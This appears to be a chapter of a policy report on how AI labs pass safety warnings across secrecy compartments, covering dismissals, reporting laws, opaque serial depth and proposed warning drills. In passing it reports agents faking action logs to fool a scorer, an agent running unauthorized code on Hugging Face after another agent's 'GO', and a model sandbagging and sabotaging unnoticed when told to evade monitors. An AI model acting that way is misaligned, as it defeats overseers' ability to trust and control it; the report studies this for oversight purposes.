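In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues add that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the work went on, and that Korbak did his best to follow them. They write that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and kept his managers informed, and that when Wang accidentally clicked on a sensitive e-mail, Wang told the executive within minutes. The three also deny being behind a leak to The Information about a new design that would make models harder to monitor, and say the leak damaged their own work.

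Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can remove every detail he considers sensitive and still share something the company wanted to protect. Wang's case, as she describes it, is about access to e-mail, not passing safety findings to anyone. OpenAI may have had good reasons to dismiss one of the three but not another.

Outsiders can't judge this, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled, who received it, which rules they broke or whether any harm followed. Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that the company hasn't disclosed its specific reasons for the firings. The three researchers haven't published the messages either, and may not be free to. METR, which presumably knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment to NPR.

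The researchers' claim of a chilling effect doesn't depend on whether OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Wang wrote that employees would conclude that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Employees who believe this will share less. If a company can't explain dismissals without revealing secrets, employees may imagine a stricter rule than the one it enforced.

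There is little evidence of how large the effect is. The letter describes former colleagues who are afraid to speak, but the people who wrote it had already left and had an interest in the dispute. An OpenAI research leader answered in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI also says it will keep working with outside evaluators. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them ongoing access much like an employee's. METR published its work on OpenAI's monitoring three weeks after the dismissals became public, but may have finished it before then.

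The dismissals also removed people who linked OpenAI to outside groups. Korbak, much like one of Allen's gatekeepers, knew what METR wanted to find out and which colleagues could answer its questions. A new contact may need months to build the same trust.

### Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had a similar dispute with Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in April 2024. That June, he published his case for tight security and gave his account of the dispute on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In 2023 he had written an internal memo saying that OpenAI's protection against theft by foreign states was badly inadequate, and had shared it with colleagues and a few leaders. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. He says the company's leaders were unhappy about this and that he received a formal warning.

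OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner over a leak. He says the "leak" was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and he says staff often shared safety ideas this way. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was already public, because OpenAI had announced a four-year plan for its research on controlling such systems.

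He also says the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written the security memo. OpenAI denies that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, led to his dismissal, and it disputes his description of its security.

| | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Korbak, Balesni and Wang, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stated reason | He leaked information | They mishandled sensitive information |
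| Contact with outsiders | Sent a document to three researchers for comment | Korbak was METR's assigned contact; Balesni worked with other companies; Wang's case concerned e-mail |
| Precautions they describe | Removed a sensitive detail | Balesni removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Contact with the board | Sent board members a security memo; received a warning | Balesni says he coordinated his work with board members and executives |
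| Specific information OpenAI objected to | One line, according to Aschenbrenner | Not disclosed |

Aschenbrenner warned about weak security and wanted much stricter compartments, but he still got into trouble for how he shared the warning. If his account of the memo is right, the conflict was over escalation more than secrecy, because his managers objected when he went past them to the people with authority over them.

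In both disputes, an employee decided what to remove from a document before sharing it, and OpenAI later objected to the sharing. An employee who does this takes a personal risk with every sanitized summary unless someone with authority approves it first. Balesni says he lost his job even though his managers supported him, so informal approval may not be enough.

### What labs must report, to whom and how fast

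Formal channels can remove some of this guesswork, because they say in advance who may receive what. The table sets out the main ones.

| Channel | What the lab or employee shares | With whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California: incident reports | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to an authority that can act, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
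| SB 53: internal use | Summaries of the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses in-house | The same office | Every three months, unless the lab sets another reasonable schedule |
| SB 53: whistleblowers | Evidence of a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate | No deadline for the employee; monthly updates from large labs on reports made through their anonymous channel |
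| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Other member companies | No public deadline |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is death or injury after someone steals or tampers with model weights, and the second is death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if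 this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The message board that an OpenAI team saw in May probably didn't qualify. Nobody was hurt, and the team may have thought it was seeing ordinary cheating. It's less clear whether the July attack qualified. Agents developed a way to fake the record of their own actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. The company could argue that the agents weren't deceiving the developer, or that their actions didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe. The law is therefore better suited to reporting disasters than to providing early warnings.

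The 15 days also start only when the company discovers the incident, so they may not have started if one team sees the signs but nobody recognizes what they mean. Other labs won't quickly learn what the state learns, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the Office of Emergency Services is to publish anonymized summaries only once a year, starting in 2027. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, so an outside evaluator or a victim doesn't have to rely on the lab to do it.

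SB 53 forbids labs to punish employees for disclosures or to prevent disclosures by contract, but these rules protect only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include a safety researcher but might not include an engineer who maintains a lab's monitoring software. California's general whistleblower law does protect any employee who reports a violation of law to the authorities. SB 53 also requires large labs to provide an anonymous internal channel and to pass reports from it to their directors at least every quarter. If the danger was serious enough, an employee with a warning like Aschenbrenner's would now have a formal way to get it to the board.

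The rules would have done little to protect Korbak's contact with METR or Balesni's with other companies, because they don't cover disclosures to evaluators or rival labs. They are designed for employees who report a danger to the authorities rather than those who talk to outsiders as part of their ordinary work. California has since enacted two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes as covering audits and independent safety assessments.

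The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. A lab has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The lab then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

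Most of these deadlines are shorter than California's usual 15 days, although none is as short as its 24-hour limit for imminent danger. Like California's, they start only when the lab learns that its model was involved. Hugging Face announced the July attack about four days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. It's also unclear how far the EU rules apply to models that a company never releases, such as the one that did most of the damage. The code asks labs to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and not to retaliate against staff who take concerns about serious risks to the authorities.

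The Frontier Model Forum is the only one of these channels that connects labs directly. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to tell one another about ways to defeat a model's safeguards, attempts to attack or steal models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The companies joined voluntarily, and the public can't see which warnings they have exchanged or how long each one took.

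A new way of tricking a model into helping with a weapon clearly belongs in this channel. A training error, such as a scoring rule that teaches models to hide their cheating, is harder to classify because it is a flaw in the lab's own methods. Neither California's law nor the EU code would require the lab to tell another lab about the error.

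## Ways to let safety knowledge cross compartments

A scoring rule that teaches models to hide their cheating is a hazard for every team that trains models, but it is also part of a lab's training method. Restricting the whole finding to one compartment keeps the warning from other teams, while sharing all of it reveals the method. Several approaches avoid this all-or-nothing choice, but each gives up some security or fails to pass on some warnings.

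### Sorting findings by use

A lab could split each finding into two parts. It would share the part others need to prevent harm, which would cover what happened, how serious it was, which systems it might affect and how to look for it. The details that mainly help someone build a better model would stay in the compartment. The team that found the problem would draft both parts, because nobody else knows enough to do it.

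Researchers and security staff will sometimes disagree about what can be shared, so someone has to decide. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reviewed how biology, cybersecurity and nuclear research handle dangerous findings. It recommended that AI labs set up review boards with members from both safety and security teams to decide what to publish. A similar board could decide what passes between compartments.

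Wasil and colleagues point out that a lab can always release information later but can't take it back. This is a good reason to withhold a technique when in doubt, but a weaker reason to withhold a warning, because the harm from a week's delay may be just as permanent. A board that handled warnings would therefore need a short deadline, after which the part describing the hazard would be shared by default.

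When a safety finding can be separated cleanly from the design details behind it, sharing the finding does little harm to security. Google, for example, described its accidental penalty on written reasoning but left out most of the design. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, all else being equal, to prefer designs in which a model has to write out long chains of reasoning. The brief warns labs about the alternatives without revealing what any member company has built.

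### Astra, where the technique is the hazard

At the start of September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved OpenAI's forthcoming model would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026) explains the technique, called recurrent depth or looping, in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*.

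An ordinary language model passes its input through a stack of layers, then writes a word or part of a word. A reasoning model writes out many steps this way, and monitors can read them. In a looped model, the output of some layers goes back through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. A rival would therefore want to copy the loops, which are also the part a monitor can't read.

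OpenAI only partly confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same week, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The card's safety overview gives no cause. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, doubts that looping is special. He argues that loops add hidden computation just as extra layers do, so making a model bigger would have the same effect.

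How much of this people need to know depends on their job. A customer who runs Astra needs to know only that its written reasoning is a less reliable guide than before. OpenAI's monitoring staff need to know whether the number of loops can increase, so they can test the monitors at the higher setting. A researcher at another lab who is choosing a design needs to know why the reasoning became less reliable. But telling that researcher might also spread the hazard. Several experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

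A number could convey the hazard without the recipe. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable intermediate step. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives an approximate formula for a standard model:

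depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width of the model's internal state, n is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. A looped model's depth is the depth of one pass times the number of loops.

A hypothetical model with 60 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text of 1,048,576 tokens has a depth of 5,580, because each layer contributes 4 × 14 + 20 + 17 = 93. Running through all the layers twice raises the depth to 11,160, and running through them ten times raises it to 55,800. Among openly available models that reason in ordinary text, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000. An otherwise identical model with 120 layers and no loops would also score 11,160, so readers can tell from the figure how much hidden computation is possible but not how the lab achieved it.

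Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks labs to publish such figures, including for in-house prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside evaluators would check the figures by interviewing employees, without seeing the designs. Employees could also tell them in confidence if a figure was false. Redwood concedes that labs would give away some intellectual property, and rivals who saw a sudden jump in a lab's figure would know there was something to look for.

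Sorting by use therefore works for part of the Astra case. The effect and the depth can be shared outside the compartment, but anyone who needs to know about the loops themselves has to be read in.

### What a reader can check in a summary

Pachocki's sentence about GPT-4 was in effect a sanitized summary, and outsiders immediately tested it. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes questions from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood that his sentence left open. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops later, whether Astra was unusually good at reasoning without writing anything down, and whether the design would make much greater depth a natural next step. The answer to any of these questions could be worrying even if Pachocki's statement was exactly true.

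Even the factor of two is hard to interpret, because it could mean a large increase in risk or a negligible one, depending on which of two estimates is closer. The post cites an experiment on how long a task a model can complete without written reasoning. That length doubled whenever the number of layers grew by a factor of about 1.3. At that rate, twice as many layers would allow tasks about six times as long (2^(ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3) ≈ 6.2). But the post warns that this estimate is shaky and that loops probably help less than new layers do. It also cites a rough calculation that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors.

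The summary also reduced OpenAI's secrecy slightly, because it was the basis for the post's guess that Astra has three or four loops. One guess does little harm, but a rival who collects several summaries may be able to infer what each one omits.

A reader who can't see the original can still search her own team's logs for the same behavior. She can also ask how many cases the writers examined, how they chose them, and whether anyone else compared the summary with the original, so every summary needs a contact who can answer questions. The outside investigators at OpenAI learned what "PHASEONE" meant only because they could go back and ask.

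The lab can also keep the original in a private, time-stamped archive, as Wasil and colleagues recommend for findings too risky to publish. The archive won't help the reader today, but the writer will know an investigator may later compare the two versions.

Labs don't yet publish enough for readers to compare them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators of how well outsiders can monitor a model's reasoning, and finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four. It also seems that no experiment has tested whether engineers act on a sanitized warning as readily as on a full one.

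### Reading safety staff into every project

A summary can leave out important information if its writer doesn't recognize that it matters. Instead, a lab could let a few safety reviewers see the original material in every compartment. They could notice that two projects have the same fault, which neither project's staff can do. METR did something similar across four companies when it compared incidents for its Frontier Risk Report.

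These reviewers would be attractive targets for spies, because an attacker who recruited one would gain access to every project. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND considered human intelligence the highest-priority threat, and RAND's list of methods includes bribery, extortion, seduction and planting job candidates. RAND's ISL5 does not allow this arrangement for the most sensitive compartments, since staff there may work in only one.

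A lab can reduce the damage from a leak by dividing the projects among more reviewers. Suppose it has seven restricted projects and wants three reviewers on each. It could give three people access to all seven projects, or give seven people access to three each: 1-2-3, 1-4-5, 1-6-7, 2-4-6, 2-5-7, 3-4-7 and 3-5-6. Under the second plan, every pair of projects has exactly one reviewer in common. The table compares the two plans, again assuming that each person has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking per year.

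| | Three reviewers, seven projects each | Seven reviewers, three projects each |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers on each project | 3 | 3 |
| Pairs of projects that one person can compare | All 21 | All 21 |
| Groups of three projects that one person can compare | All 35 | 7 of 35 |
| Chance of at least one leak in a year | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Projects that one leaker can expose | 7 | 3 |

The second plan makes a leak more likely but keeps any one leaker from exposing everything. It is worse at catching a danger that shows up as a faint sign in each of three projects. The figures assume that all reviewers are equally likely to leak. If spies focused on the three people who knew everything and raised each person's risk of leaking to 1 in 40 a year, the chance of a leak under the first plan would be about 7 percent a year.

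Access doesn't guarantee that reviewers see what matters. At Oak Ridge, Segrè noticed the boxes in one room but missed the ones on the other side of the wall. Reviewers with seven projects each might read only what the teams chose to show them. It would help to pick reviewers whom colleagues already consult, like Allen's gatekeepers, and to give them raw incident records and training logs. They often wouldn't need the recipe itself.

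### One safety team or specialists in every team

Labs also have to decide which teams safety staff belong to and whom they report to. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and handed its work to senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) and *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (TNW, 2026) both repeat the Financial Times report, so neither independently confirms it.

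On August 18 OpenAI told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. TNW notes that the two sides agree that the work is divided by subject among senior staff, but dispute whether the result still counts as a team.

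For safety knowledge, it matters more whether those leaders can compare what they find, which isn't clear from OpenAI's statement. If they can see one another's projects, or if Jain can see them all, the new arrangement may work as well as the old one. But if each sees only one area, a model that is slightly worrying in three areas may not alarm anyone.

Specialists who work inside a research team hear about odd results early, often before anyone would write them down. They need access to only one compartment, so they add little security risk. But each is alone among colleagues who want to finish the project. In Stasser and Titus's experiments, where groups chose between candidates, a member who disagreed with everyone else never got their candidate chosen. A central group can compare projects and has its own boss, but it needs access to many compartments. TNW adds that people can end up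 filing warnings with such a group that nobody acts on.

In early August, after the reorganization, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached the company's critical threshold. This seems to support the new structure, but the company hasn't said who made the decision, and the old team may have done much of the groundwork.

A lab could combine the two by placing specialists in research teams, having them report to a central head of safety, and holding a regular meeting where they compare hazards without discussing recipes. Whatever structure it chooses, keeping it for a while helps, because employees have to relearn whom to tell after every change. By TNW's count, Preparedness was the third safety group OpenAI had broken up, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams.

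### Channels that bypass the compartments

Some warnings are too urgent to hold for a weekly meeting. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has connected its monitoring of models' reasoning to automatic alerts that page both researchers and security engineers. The monitoring now covers all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The alerts can go out even if no researcher recognizes the danger, knows whom to call or feels free to do so. But they rely on reasoning that people can read, so Astra's lower monitorability is a problem for them too. Whoever is paged may also need immediate access to a restricted project to judge whether the alarm is real.

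Some warnings will still have to come from people, as they long have in aviation. In December 1974 an airliner hit a hillside in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely missed the hill. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at other airlines.

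The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers and mechanics report such near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does. NASA removes identifying details and sends out alerts about the hazards. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. People have sent in about two million reports.

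An AI lab could copy the main idea by naming a small group to take reports from any compartment and promising that telling this group too much in good faith won't count as breaking the secrecy rules. Employees would no longer have to decide what to remove from their reports. They would be less protected than pilots, because colleagues on a twelve-person project can often guess who wrote an anonymous report. Their reports would also be more sensitive, since pilots describe aircraft and procedures that the whole industry already knows. The group's collection of every project's failures would be a target for theft.

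US intelligence agencies tried a much broader way of sharing information after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In early 2000 the CIA had learned that one of the future hijackers had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it didn't have them put on a watchlist until August 2001. When an FBI agent then asked to join the search for one of them, a colleague told him that the rules forbade it because he worked on criminal cases. The commission that investigated the attacks concluded that the people involved had misunderstood the rules.

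In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission objected that need-to-know assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It wanted agencies to share more by default and to begin each report with the version that could be shared most widely. Readers who needed more detail could then ask for it. This is much like reporting a hazard separately from the instructions for reproducing it.

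Agencies put far more material on shared networks, and a large leak followed. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables and gave them to WikiLeaks. The cables came from embassies worldwide, and most had nothing to do with her work. The State Department then cut the military network off from its database of cables, which undid part of the reform. Later leaks by Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira are weaker evidence against sharing, because both had technical jobs that gave them wide access to computer systems.

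It's hard to say whether the reform did more good than harm, because the attacks it may have prevented would usually go unreported, while leaks make the news. But the CIA's failure in 2000 was that it didn't send two names to the people who kept the watchlist, and it could have sent them without opening an archive like the one Manning took. A lab can likewise send every technical employee a short description of a hazard, with someone to contact, and still keep the project's files closed.

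### AI assistants as messengers

An AI assistant could help address the commission's objection because it can search for people who need a warning even when no one knows in advance who they are. If it could read every compartment's incident records, a researcher who described a strange result to it would learn only that another team had seen something similar. The assistant would ask a reviewer approved for both projects to put the two teams in touch.

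Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and research tools with broad access might accidentally show restricted information to people not approved to see it. An attacker might also tamper with a model's training data so that it reveals secrets in response to a trigger. Even an assistant that only answers yes or no can reveal a lot, because twenty well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million (2^20). The lab would have to limit and log the questions, which could again make an honest safety researcher look like someone trying to steal secrets.

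AI assistants would also pose a danger that human messengers don't. Their network would give agents a way to pass messages between tasks, which OpenAI's agents had to improvise in July. OpenAI found that its agents didn't reliably distrust goals that came from other agents. One had decided against running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another posted "GO" on the message board. An assistant might also have to carry warnings about models much like itself. It would be safer to let the assistant suggest recipients and have a person send the warning.

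### A proposed test

A lab could measure how well warnings cross compartments by sending harmless test warnings. Staff would know that tests happen but not when, as with fire drills. This is a proposal, and no lab seems to have published results from such a test.

1. One person from safety and one from security invent a fault, for example in a logging tool, and write down in advance who would need to hear about it.
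2. They give the warning to one employee, as if it came from an ordinary monitor.
3. They record when each person on the list hears of it, and ask each one what they would do about it.
4. They reveal the test after 72 hours, or earlier if someone is about to stop real work because of it.

The main result is the share of listed people who heard within a given number of hours. The lab needs three kinds of route to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of ordinary distance between teams. The figures here are invented.

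| Route of the warning | Share reached in 72 hours | Median time for those reached |
|---|---|---|
| Within one team | 90% | 2 hours |
| Between two teams with no secrecy rule between them | 65% | 15 hours |
| Between two compartments | 40% | 40 hours |

In this example, working in separate teams accounts for a drop of 25 percentage points, and the compartments account for another 25. If the last two rows had been the same, looser secrecy rules probably wouldn't have helped. The pairs of teams should be similar in size, distance and how often they work together, or the comparison could mislead.

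The lab would need many tests. If the people on a list tend to either all hear a warning or all miss it, sending 20 warnings by each route would leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points on the difference between two routes, which is larger than the difference. Sending 100 by each route would reduce the margin to about 13 points, but staff might learn to ignore real warnings after so many false alarms. Labs could spread the tests over several years or combine their results.

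The same test can also measure how well a channel protects secrets. The testers would add an invented secret to each warning, such as the name of a training method that doesn't exist, and count how many people outside the compartment learned it. A channel that delivered the warning to 90 percent of the people who needed it, without revealing the secret to any of them, would be better than one that reached everyone but leaked the secret every time.

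This version tests whether people pass on a warning, but not whether they recognize one. At OpenAI in May, the team that saw the message board may have taken it for ordinary cheating. A harder version would also test recognition. The testers would plant a strange entry in a training log without telling anyone, and start timing when the entry appeared.
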